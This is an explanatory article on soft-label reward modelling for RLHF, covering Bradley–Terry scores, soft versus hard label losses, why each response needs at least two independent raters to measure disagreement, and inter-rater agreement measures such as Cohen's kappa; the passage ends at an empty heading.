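# Soft-label reward modelling and the need for at least two raters per response

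## What is a soft label, and how does a reward model use it?

Soft-label reward modelling is a way of training AI systems on human judgements that records how people's votes split. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly refine them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. Developers use this score as a cheap substitute for asking a person.

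Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n candidate responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used best-of-n sampling in *Peering Through Preferences* because it is simple and performs robustly. With either method, the reward model's errors about people's preferences carry over into the responses.

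The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people judge under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable raters may disagree. Developers therefore have to decide what to record when raters disagree.

### One comparison, four votes

Suppose a prompt asks how to tell a friend that her business plan is weak. The first response is blunt and specific, and the second is gentle and rather vague. Three of four raters prefer the first, and one prefers the second.

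A prompt with its two candidate responses makes up a comparison, and there are two ways to write down the result of this one. A hard label records only the winner: 1 for the first response (it would be 0 had the second won). A soft label, $s$, records the fraction of raters who preferred the first response. If each vote for the first response counts as 1 and each vote for the second as 0, the soft label is the average of the votes:

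$$s = \frac{1+1+1+0}{4} = 0.75$$

A unanimous vote would also have produced the hard label 1, so anyone who sees only that label cannot tell a 3–1 vote from a 4–0 vote. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, report that typical alignment datasets reduce several votes to one majority decision, and that several high-profile deployments have used only the binary result for training.

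The soft label is an estimate of the population share, $p^*$, the fraction of all raters in the population who would prefer the first response. Nobody observes $p^*$. Even if it were exactly 0.75, four raters drawn at random would split three to one for the first response only about 42% of the time.

### How a score becomes a probability

A reward model outputs scores, while the label is a share of votes. The standard rule for connecting them is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. For example, a judge would prefer an item with strength 3 to an item with strength 1 three times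 out of four.

Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so developers write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number. The formula then becomes

$$q = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $q$ is the predicted share, the fraction of raters the reward model predicts will prefer the first response, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, or sigmoid. Equal scores give a predicted share of 0.5. If the first response leads by one point, the predicted share is 0.73, and if it leads by three points, the share is 0.95. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the rule to clips of behaviour, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

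The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 5 and 4 yield the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104, so you can't tell from a single score how good a response is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measuring device.

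The model's usual derivation also assumes that every response has one true value and that each vote is a noisy reading of it. Halpern and colleagues object that this treats raters as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". Under this assumption, the dissenting rater in the example made an error, when she may care more about kindness than about detail. A developer can still use the formula to match a vote share without accepting that assumption, though what one score per response can express is a separate question.

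### What each label does in training

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number. They then adjust its parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of how far its predictions lie from the labels. Write $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$ for the score difference. For a hard label of 1, the cross-entropy loss is

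$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

and for a soft label it is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\big[\,s\,\ln \sigma(\Delta) + (1-s)\,\ln(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big]$$

The hard loss is the soft loss with $s = 1$. The difference in behaviour comes from the slope. Differentiating the soft loss with respect to $\Delta$ gives $\sigma(\Delta) - s$, the predicted share minus the observed one. Training widens the gap while the prediction is too low, narrows it when the prediction is too high, and comes to rest where the two agree. For $s = 0.75$ that means

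$$\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

With the hard label the slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$, which is negative at every finite difference. There is no resting point. At a difference of 1.1 the loss still falls if the gap grows, and the same is true at 5 and at 50. The losses for the example comparison are:

| Score difference $\Delta$ | Predicted share $q$ | Loss with hard label 1 | Loss with soft label 0.75 |
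|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.26 |

The soft loss never reaches zero, even at its minimum. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) splits the loss into two parts: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between the predicted and observed shares, and the entropy of the label, which no prediction can change. For a 3–1 vote, the entropy, and therefore the minimum loss, is 0.56. A developer who compares raw losses across datasets should expect higher losses where raters disagree more, even from an equally good reward model.

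Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, also point out that a hard label's target probability of 1 is attainable only at an infinite score difference, which leaves training prone to overfitting. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. In practice, score differences stay finite because developers stop training early (Halpern and colleagues train for a single pass through the data) and because one set of parameters has to fit thousands of comparisons. The effect still appears in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, where Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one Bradley–Terry model on vote shares and another on majority winners. The model trained on vote shares produced smaller score differences.

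A developer can use hard votes without losing information by entering each one as a separate training example. When four votes split three to one, three examples contribute $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$ and one contributes $-\ln(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. The sum is exactly four times the soft loss, so its minimum is again at $\Delta = \ln 3$, although the comparison counts four times as heavily as one with a single vote. Taking the majority and discarding the individual votes loses the information about how the raters split.

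Squared error also works with fractional labels. Halpern and colleagues minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed shares, and for a single comparison this loss is lowest at the same prediction as cross-entropy.

### Label smoothing and stated confidence

Other numbers between 0 and 1 turn up in reward-model training, and two of them are easy to take for a vote share.

Label smoothing is a general machine-learning technique for restraining overconfident models. The developer replaces every hard label of 1 with a slightly lower figure, such as 0.9. This stops the score difference from growing without limit, since with a target of 0.9 it settles at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. But the developer picks the 0.9 and applies it to every comparison, so the 3–1 vote gets the same label as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues therefore distinguish training on soft labels from methods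 that "merely smooth hard labels". Soft labels restrain the score difference only where raters disagree. A 4–0 vote has a soft label of 1, so its score difference can still grow without limit.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that researchers can obtain soft labels implicitly, by aggregating the hard choices of several people, or explicitly, by asking people for probabilities. A vote share and a rater's stated confidence can differ widely. In the example, all four raters might be entirely sure of their choice, and the vote would still be 3–1. A single rater who is "75% sure" has described her own doubt, and other people may all agree with her. Whether such reports can replace a second rater is partly an empirical question. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early paper that used video-like clips, stored each judgement as a distribution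 over the two options and recorded an even split when the person marked both as equally good. That 0.5 came from one undecided person, whereas a 0.5 from a vote can come from two people with firm and opposite views.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which can come from either several people's votes or an AI system's scores. Kim and colleagues compute their soft targets by multiplying the gap between two quality ratings by a constant and passing the result through the logistic function. On one of their datasets, GPT-4 gives the ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, and they tune the constant for accuracy on held-out data. With a constant of 0.55, a gap of two points becomes a label of 0.75. The loss function treats this label the same as the 0.75 from the four raters, although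 it doesn't reflect any disagreement between raters. Anyone who downloads a dataset with fractional labels needs to check how its makers obtained them.

### When raters score each response separately

So far the raters have compared the two responses directly, but many projects ask them to score each response separately, for instance from 1 to 7. A developer can train a reward model directly on these scores by regression, but must first convert them into votes to get a soft label.

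The conversion works rater by rater. If a rater gave the first response 5 and the second 4, she has in effect voted for the first. The developer repeats this for each rater who scored both responses and then takes the fraction as before. Suppose the four raters gave these scores:

| Rater | First response | Second response | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | first |
| B | 4 | 3 | first |
| C | 6 | 5 | first |
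| D | 1 | 7 | second |

The soft label is again 0.75. Averaging the ratings before comparing them would have favoured the second response, 4.75 to 4.0. Averaging lets rater D's strong preference outweigh the other three raters, while voting counts only which response she preferred. Neither method is neutral, but only voting estimates the share of people who prefer a response.

The same rater must have scored both responses. If rater B had scored only the first response and rater C only the second, comparing B's 4 with C's 5 would favour the second response, even though both raters prefer the first, because C scores more generously.

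Computing a soft label also requires a rule for ties. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, while Halpern and colleagues leave ties out when they process MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per comparison. If two raters prefer the first response, one prefers the second and one calls a tie, the label is 0.625 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second. Fang and colleagues also discard every comparison with a label of exactly 0.5, which removes the cases in which raters were most evenly divided.

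Converted scores and direct choices may not measure the same thing. Bansal and colleagues collected both for 500 comparisons and found that the human scores and choices disagreed in 58% of them. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because they allowed three outcomes (first, second or equal), so a tie in the scores and a clear choice in the comparison counted as a mismatch. Raters also disagree with each other: on direct comparisons, a fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit for some ties. The mismatches between scores and choices were concentrated among responses that raters saw as close in quality. Still, it would be unwise to combine converted scores and direct votes in one soft label without checking that they agree.

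### The two-rater requirement

Halpern and colleagues word their requirement for a dataset differently in two places. In the main text, they write that "every comparison must be rated by more than one annotator" (that is, rater). In the appendix, they apply the requirement to responses instead of comparisons, writing that "every response is evaluated by at least two independent annotators", who may be people or distinct reward models. They require this so that disagreement in the soft labels can be estimated.

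A soft label requires at least two raters who have each judged both responses in the comparison. Requiring two raters per response is equivalent when the same raters judge both responses, and weaker otherwise. If two people score the first response and two others score the second, each response has two raters, but nobody has expressed a preference between them. Direct comparisons can fail in a similar way. If one rater compares the first response with the second and another compares the first with a third, the first response has two raters, but only one of them has compared it with the second.

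"Independent" here means what Halpern and colleagues assume when they model the votes, that the raters of a comparison are separate random draws from the population. The number who favour the first response then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. One person who votes twice therefore does not count as two independent raters. Neither do two people who confer, or a rater and a reviewer who sees the rater's answer before giving his own, because the second vote then partly repeats the first. Two copies of one reward model would not count either, for the same reason. Independent raters need not disagree or even differ much in background; if one response is plainly better, they will mostly choose it.

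Each response needs at least two raters, because with only one the soft label is always 0 or 1, identical to the hard label, even when the population is evenly divided. Two raters still give a coarse measurement, since they can produce only the soft labels 0, 0.5 and 1. A soft label of 0.75, as in the example, takes at least four.

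## Why does each response need at least two raters?

A single vote is an unbiased estimate of the population share $p^*$, meaning that it can be far off in any one case but doesn't tend to be too high or too low. If 70% of raters would prefer the first response, a randomly drawn rater votes for it with probability 0.7, so the vote, written as 1 or 0, equals 0.7 on average. But one vote can't provide an unbiased estimate of how much raters disagree.

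### Why one vote cannot measure disagreement

The disagreement rate is the probability that two raters drawn at random choose differently on the same comparison. Either rater may be the one who prefers the first response, and each case has probability $p^*(1-p^*)$, so the rate is

$$D = 2p^*(1-p^*)$$

It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly.

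Suppose a developer has one vote and wants to turn it into an estimate of $D$. Any rule for doing so comes down to two numbers: $a$, the estimate if the vote is 1, and $b$, the estimate if the vote is 0. The expected value of the estimate is

$$p^*a + (1-p^*)\,b = b + (a-b)\,p^*$$

This is a straight line in $p^*$, whereas $D$ is a curve. For the rule to be unbiased, they would have to be equal for every $p^*$. The disagreement rate is zero at $p^*=0$, so $b$ must be zero. It is also zero at $p^*=1$, so $a$ must be zero too. The rule then always returns zero, which is wrong for every comparison on which anybody disagrees. Every rule that uses a single vote can be written with some choice of $a$ and $b$, so none of them is unbiased.

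A second vote solves the problem because the developer can now look at pairs. If $k$ of $n$ raters prefer the first response, $k(n-k)$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs of raters differ. The share of pairs that differ is

$$\hat D = \frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{2n\,s(1-s)}{n-1}$$

Every pair of raters differs with probability $D$, so the average over pairs has expected value $D$ and the estimate is unbiased. In the 3–1 vote on the business-plan responses, three of the six pairs differ, which gives 0.5. If the true share is 0.75, the true rate is 0.375, so this vote overstates it. A 4–0 vote on the same comparison would have given 0, and over many four-rater votes the estimates average 0.375. With two raters the estimate is either 0 or 1, and with one rater the formula divides by zero because there are no pairs.

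Putting the soft label straight into the formula for $D$ gives $2s(1-s)$, which on average is only $(n-1)/n$ of the true disagreement. With four raters, this estimate misses a quarter of the disagreement, and with two raters it misses half. With one rater it is always zero, so a dataset of single votes would appear to come from a population in perfect agreement.

The same argument applies when raters score each response separately, and this is where the requirement of two raters per response applies most literally. The natural measure of disagreement is the variance of the scores that different people would give the response. A single score gives no indication of this variance, but half the squared difference between two independent scores is an unbiased estimate of it. For example, scores of 5 and 3 give an estimate of 2.

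### Two worlds with identical single votes

Adding raters to each comparison costs money, but a developer can't make up for single votes by collecting many more of them. Two imaginary worlds show why. In the divided world, every comparison splits the population 50/50. In the unanimous world, all raters agree on every comparison, preferring the first response in half of the comparisons and the second in the other half.

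| | Divided world | Unanimous world |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | all 0.5 | half 1, half 0 |
| Single votes for the first response | 50% | 50% |
| Two votes, both for the first | 25% | 50% |
| Two votes, both for the second | 25% | 50% |
| Two votes that differ | 50% | 0% |

With only one vote per comparison, even a million votes would look the same in both worlds. Ten comparisons with two votes each are nearly always enough to tell the worlds apart, because in the divided world the two votes would agree on all ten comparisons only about once in a thousand attempts.

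*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to explain why a second rater is needed. Suppose a model gives each scan in a group a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per scan can't show which is true. A second, independent opinion on each scan can, because doctors will disagree about the same scan only if it is ambiguous.

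Developers need to distinguish the two cases because further training can help in only one of them. If raters are unanimous on every comparison, a reward model that predicts 0.5 everywhere is wrong by 0.5 each time, and a better model could in principle remove all of that error. The same predictions are already perfect if raters are evenly divided on every comparison. Uncertainty from variation in the thing being predicted is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty from what the model has failed to learn is called epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues note that some fields can't obtain a second label, since a patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once. A developer collecting preference data can always ask another person.

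The example is an instance of a more general result. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) studied a large collection of coins, each with its own unknown bias $p$. They showed that $t$ tosses of each coin give no information about the biases beyond their first $t$ moments, which are the average of $p$, the average of $p^2$ and so on up to $p^t$. Votes on comparisons have the same structure. The average disagreement rate of a dataset is twice the average of $p^*$ minus twice the average of $p^{*2}$, so it depends on the second moment, while single votes determine only the first.

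Collecting two votes per response also helps developers interpret individual soft labels. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, each coin in a collection is tossed twice and the four possible outcomes are equally common, so nearly all the coins must be fair. If a coin landed heads twice, its observed share of heads is 1, but its true chance of heads is probably close to 0.5. Similarly, a developer in the divided world who had seen how often pairs of raters differ would know that a 2–0 vote doesn't mean all raters would agree.

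Two raters per comparison are enough to estimate how much people disagree on average, but not whether the disagreement is spread evenly across comparisons or concentrated in some of them. Suppose that in one dataset, the share of people who prefer the first response is 0.25 for half the comparisons and 0.75 for the other half. In another, people are evenly split on three quarters of the comparisons and unanimous on the rest, favouring each response equally often. Both datasets have an average disagreement rate of 0.375, and every combination of two votes is equally common in both. Three votes per comparison don't distinguish these datasets either, but four do.

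### The noise floor

Disagreement also affects how developers evaluate a reward model. They want to know how far the predicted share $q$ is from the population share $p^*$, but they can only compare it with the soft label $s$. Halpern and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that the second comparison gives a systematically larger error, and the steps are short. Insert $p^*$ into the squared difference and expand:

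$$(q-s)^2 = (q-p^*)^2 + 2(q-p^*)(p^*-s) + (p^*-s)^2$$

Now average over the random choice of raters. The soft label equals $p^*$ on average, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the variance of a share based on $n$ independent votes, $p^*(1-p^*)/n$. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-s)^2\big] = (q-p^*)^2 + \frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}$$

The first part is the model's real error. The second is the noise floor, the error that even a perfect prediction would have because only $n$ people voted. The derivation requires that the prediction does not depend on the votes used to test it, so it applies only to held-out data.

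For a comparison with a population share of 0.7, the floor is:

| Raters | Noise floor | Measured error of a model that predicts 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.0525 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.031 |

The model's real error is 0.01 in every row, but its raw error is nearly four times as high with two raters as with ten. Raw errors are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of raters. The four datasets that Halpern and colleagues use average between 3.5 and 10 raters per comparison.

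A developer can correct for the floor by estimating it from the votes. The expected value of $s(1-s)$ is $p^*(1-p^*)(n-1)/n$, slightly less than $p^*(1-p^*)$, because the soft label itself varies. Dividing by $n-1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}\right] = \frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}$$

which is exactly the floor. This is the estimated disagreement rate $\hat D$ divided by $2n$, so it needs at least two raters for the same reason.

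The correction works only on average. Suppose a prediction of 0.7 is perfect and there are two raters. If both prefer the first response, the squared error is 0.09 and the estimated floor is 0. If both prefer the second, the error is 0.49 and the floor is again 0. If they differ, the error is 0.04 and the estimated floor is 0.25, so the corrected error is −0.21, which is impossible for a single comparison. These outcomes have probabilities 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42, so the corrected errors average exactly zero, as they should for a perfect prediction.

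With single votes the developer can't make this correction. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for a large group of comparisons, and 70% of the single votes favour the first response. The mean squared error is then 0.21. If 70% of raters would favour the first response in every comparison, all of that error is noise. If all raters would favour the first response in 70% of the comparisons and the second in the rest, all of it is the model's real error. The developer can't tell from single votes which of these cases holds, or whether the truth is somewhere in between.

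### The case for single votes

Lemma 1 can also be used to argue against requiring two raters. The noise floor doesn't depend on the reward model, so it adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the parameters. With enough data, the parameters that best fit the observed votes are therefore also those closest to the population shares. Halpern and colleagues conclude that minimising the observed loss is sound despite the floor, and the reasoning holds for one rater as well as for ten. Similarly, a developer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better can test both on the same single votes, because the floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

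Cross-entropy has the same property because it is linear in the label. Averaging the loss over raters replaces a single vote with $p^*$, so the best prediction is $q=p^*$. A developer with one vote on each of a hundred thousand prompts is therefore training toward the same ideal solution as one who knows every population share.

Hard labels don't drive the score difference towards infinity here, as long as the reward model makes the same prediction for many comparisons. If it makes the same prediction for ten comparisons and seven of the ten votes favour the first response, the predicted share settles at 0.7.

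The objection is correct that a reward model can learn fractional preferences from data with only one vote per comparison, so training one does not require two raters. But the argument depends on the model being able to distinguish all comparisons on which raters split differently, and having enough data to do so. In practice, the model must infer the split on each comparison from votes on others that it treats as similar, and single votes don't show whether those comparisons really are similar.

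Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for a thousand comparisons. In 500 of them everyone prefers the first response, and in the other 500 only 40% of people do. If each comparison gets one vote, about 700 of the votes will favour the first response, as predicted. The model is calibrated by the usual test, because the votes match the prediction on average across comparisons with the same prediction. Yet every prediction is wrong by 0.3, and in half the comparisons the model favours the response that most people like less. Best-of-n sampling with this model would give users the less popular response in those cases.

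Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, describe this error, known as the grouping loss, and explain that it is easier to bound from below than from above. A developer with single votes might sort the thousand comparisons by topic and find that the first response wins all the votes on programming questions and 40% on personal advice. That would prove the grouping is too coarse. But if no sorting shows a difference, the developer still can't rule one out, because nobody may have thought to check the relevant feature.

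With two votes per comparison, the developer doesn't need to guess the feature. If all thousand shares were 0.7, about 420 pairs of votes would differ. In the example only about 240 do, all of them in the group with a share of 0.4. When a prediction matches the average share of its group, the variance of the true shares around it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p^*) = q(1-q) - \frac{D}{2} = 0.21 - 0.12 = 0.09$$

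where $D$ is now the group's average disagreement rate. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, the actual size of the model's error. The calculation does not identify which comparisons have which share, since two votes are too few for that, but it shows that the predictions are wrong and by how much.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other, which they call cheating. If the model's prediction already matches the true distribution, seeing one answer doesn't help it predict the other. In the example it would help. One vote for the first response raises the probability that the next vote agrees from 0.7 to 0.83, because such a vote is more likely to have come from a unanimous comparison. Multiplying this increase by 0.7 gives 0.09 again. On CIFAR-10H, a set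 of images labelled by many people, the method outperformed several existing ways of estimating a model's uncertainty.

Some existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty need only one answer per question. A developer can train several models (an ensemble) and use the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty, or use a Bayesian method that starts from assumptions about the process behind the data. Johnson and colleagues tested such methods on a simple artificial problem. Even with a large sample, both an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method) gave confident but wrong answers, because their built-in assumptions didn't fit the data. Another method's uncertainty estimates were high in a region where its predictions were good. In general, with one answer per question, nobody can tell how close a model is to the true probabilities without assuming something about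 them.

A developer could combine these approaches in one dataset by collecting single votes on most comparisons and a second vote on a random sample, then using the sample to check the model. For questions with two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues prove that a separate set of paired answers is enough to construct valid confidence intervals for the true probabilities, even if the model is poorly calibrated. This looks like a sensible compromise for training one reward model and finding out how far to trust it. However, it doesn't produce soft labels for the remaining comparisons, so it isn't enough for a method like that of Halpern and colleagues, which uses the observed share of votes in each comparison as its target.

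### Separate votes or one majority label?

For estimating shares, keeping only the majority winner of several votes is worse than having a single vote. One vote equals the population share on average. The majority of several votes doesn't, because a majority is more one-sided than the population it comes from. For a population share of 0.7, a reward model that learns from many similar comparisons would settle at these values:

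| Votes behind each majority label | Labels that favour the first response | Resulting score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 78% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.21 |

The more raters the developer pays for, the more the model exaggerates the agreement among them.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the theory for a simpler model than a neural network. Each item has a list of numerical features, and a labeller's probability of answering yes is the logistic function of a weighted sum of these features. The direction of the weights determines which answer is more likely, and their size determines how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. The paper compares a model fitted to all $m$ labels of each item with one fitted to the majority label.

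A model fitted to majority labels and one fitted to all labels both recover the right direction for the weights, but only the one fitted to all labels also recovers the right size. With $m$ labellers per item, majority labels inflate the weights in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. They also make the estimated direction less precise, with a variance that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ instead of $1/m$, because majority labels are informative only for items close to an even split. If 90% of people favour an answer, the majority of a large panel will favour it nearly every time, so the label can't distinguish this item from one with 99% support.

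The advantage in precision depends on having the right model. If labellers follow different probability curves, or if the true curve isn't logistic, the variance of the direction estimated from all labels stops improving as $m$ grows, while majority labels keep their slower improvement. Cheng and colleagues therefore see practical value in majority labels when nobody can model the uncertainty correctly. But the weights estimated from majority labels are still inflated, so they remain a problem for anyone interested in shares. The theory also assumes that all labellers weigh the features in the same direction and differ only in how noisily they answer, so it doesn't cover raters with different values. It shows that majority labels distort probabilities even when every disagreement is noise.

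*To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) is more favourable to aggregation. It finds that training on aggregated labels is generally better than training on separate ones once there are enough labellers per item. But it treats the votes as noisy labels and judges the classifier by how close it comes to the best achievable one. Majority voting removes errors if each item has a correct answer, but when the target is the share of people who prefer a response, it discards votes that count towards that share.

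Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained one model on the full distribution of people's labels and another on the majority label, ten times each, on three classification datasets. Training on the full distribution reduced the divergence between predicted and human distributions from 0.60 to 0.41 on ambiguous images, from 0.37 to 0.32 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.43 to 0.36 on judgements of politeness. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone, and the mean of the three is about 20%. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not change significantly on the other two. These results support keeping all the votes rather than reducing them to a majority label. They don't rebut the argument for single votes, because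 Singh and colleagues did not train a model on one randomly chosen label per item.

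## How is disagreement between raters measured?

Researchers can describe disagreement on a single comparison by how the votes split, for example with a soft label. For a whole dataset, they usually publish one coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa, which summarises how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce.

### The split on one comparison

If a fraction $s$ of the raters prefer the first response, four quantities describe the vote. The soft label is $s$ itself. The majority share is the larger of $s$ and $1-s$. The variance is $s(1-s)$, and the entropy is $-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$. With four raters they take these values:

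| Votes (first–second) | Soft label | Majority share | Variance | Entropy | Pairs of raters that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 3 of 6 |
| 2–2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 4 of 6 |
| 1–3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 3 of 6 |

Only the soft label shows which response won. If every comparison has the same number of raters, the other measures all rank the comparisons in the same order, so it matters little which of them a developer uses to find the most contested ones.

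The choice of measure matters more when responses have different numbers of raters, because small panels look more unanimous than the population they are drawn from. Suppose the population is evenly split, so the true majority share is 0.5. The majority share averages 0.69 with four random raters, is at least 0.67 with three, and is always 1 with one. Variance and entropy are too low on average for the same reason. The share of differing pairs doesn't have this bias, as the previous section showed.

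When raters have more than two options, the majority share also doesn't reflect how the remaining votes are divided. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) gives an example in which 11 raters split 5–3–2–1 over four categories, so 14 of the 55 pairs of raters agree, or about 25%. If they had split 5–5–1, the majority share would still be 5 out of 11, but 20 pairs would agree.

When raters give numerical scores, a measure of disagreement needs to account for how far apart the scores are. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which AI systems had to predict how people's judgements are distributed. In one of its datasets, four people rated how far two questions are paraphrases of each other on a scale from −5 to 5. One pair of questions received −3, −1, 4 and 5. These scores have the same entropy as 2, 3, 4 and 5, since both sets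 contain four different values, but about nine times the variance. The organisers therefore measured a system's error on such scales by how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the observed distribution.

### Agreement between two raters

The simplest measure for a whole dataset is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. Suppose raters A and B judge the same 100 comparisons:

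| | B prefers first | B prefers second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers first | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| A prefers second | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 comparisons, so the raw agreement $A_o$ is 0.75. But two people who never read the responses would also agree quite often. If A picked the first response at random 55% of the time and B did so 60% of the time, their expected agreement would be

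$$A_e = 0.55\times0.60 + 0.45\times0.40 = 0.51$$

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e} = \frac{0.75-0.51}{1-0.51} \approx 0.49$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything lower.

Several other coefficients use the same formula with a different $A_e$, because each makes a different assumption about how raters would choose by chance (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). Bennett's S assumes that they would use all categories equally often, which gives $A_e=0.5$ and a coefficient of 0.50 in the example. Scott's pi assumes that both raters have the same distribution over categories, estimated from their pooled choices, while Cohen's kappa uses a separate distribution for each rater. In the example, pi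 and kappa are both 0.49.

The coefficients differ more when the two raters choose the categories at different rates. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several tables with 60% raw agreement. In one, both raters choose the first category 60% of the time, and kappa is 0.17. In another, one rater chooses it 60% of the time and the other only 30%, and kappa rises to 0.26. Kappa rises because raters who choose the categories at different rates have a lower expected agreement, so the same number of matches produces a higher score. This is undesirable for preference data, where a rater may choose the first response too often because of its position.

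### Why chance agreement is one half

Developers commonly randomise which response appears first. The shuffle then decides whether a rater's favourite is in first or second place, so each rater should choose the first position about half the time, whatever her tastes. Two unrelated votes therefore match with probability

$$0.5\times0.5 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.5$$

and kappa reduces to $2A_o-1$, which is also Bennett's S. Artstein and Poesio criticise S because researchers can raise it by adding categories that nobody uses. That objection has no force here, because there are exactly two options and the shuffle makes them equally likely.

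If the order of the responses isn't randomised, kappa depends on how the developer arranges them. Suppose the first response always comes from a newer model. Two raters both prefer the newer model's response in 75 comparisons and the older model's in 5. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater preferring the newer model's response in 10. Each rater therefore chooses the first response 85% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.745, and kappa is 0.22. If the developer shuffles the positions before calculating, the expected agreement falls to about 0.5 and kappa rises to about 0.60, although the raters' preferences are the same. The lower kappa reflects how well the raters agree on which comparisons are exceptions to the newer model's general advantage. The higher kappa is usually more relevant for reward modelling because it reflects how often they agree on the winner.

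Under randomisation, kappa also has a simple connection with the population share $p^*$. If the raters of each comparison are random draws from the population, raw agreement is one minus the disagreement rate, so for comparisons with the same degree of support

$$\kappa = 1 - 4p^*(1-p^*) = (2p^*-1)^2$$

The square makes kappa look low even when most people agree:

| Support for the more popular response, in every comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
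|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A tie option lowers the agreement expected by chance. If each rater calls a tie 10% of the time and splits the other votes evenly, chance agreement is 41.5%. It would be one third if raters used all three options equally, but they rarely do. Raw agreement of 60% is therefore a better result in a dataset that allows ties than in one that doesn't.

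### Rare labels

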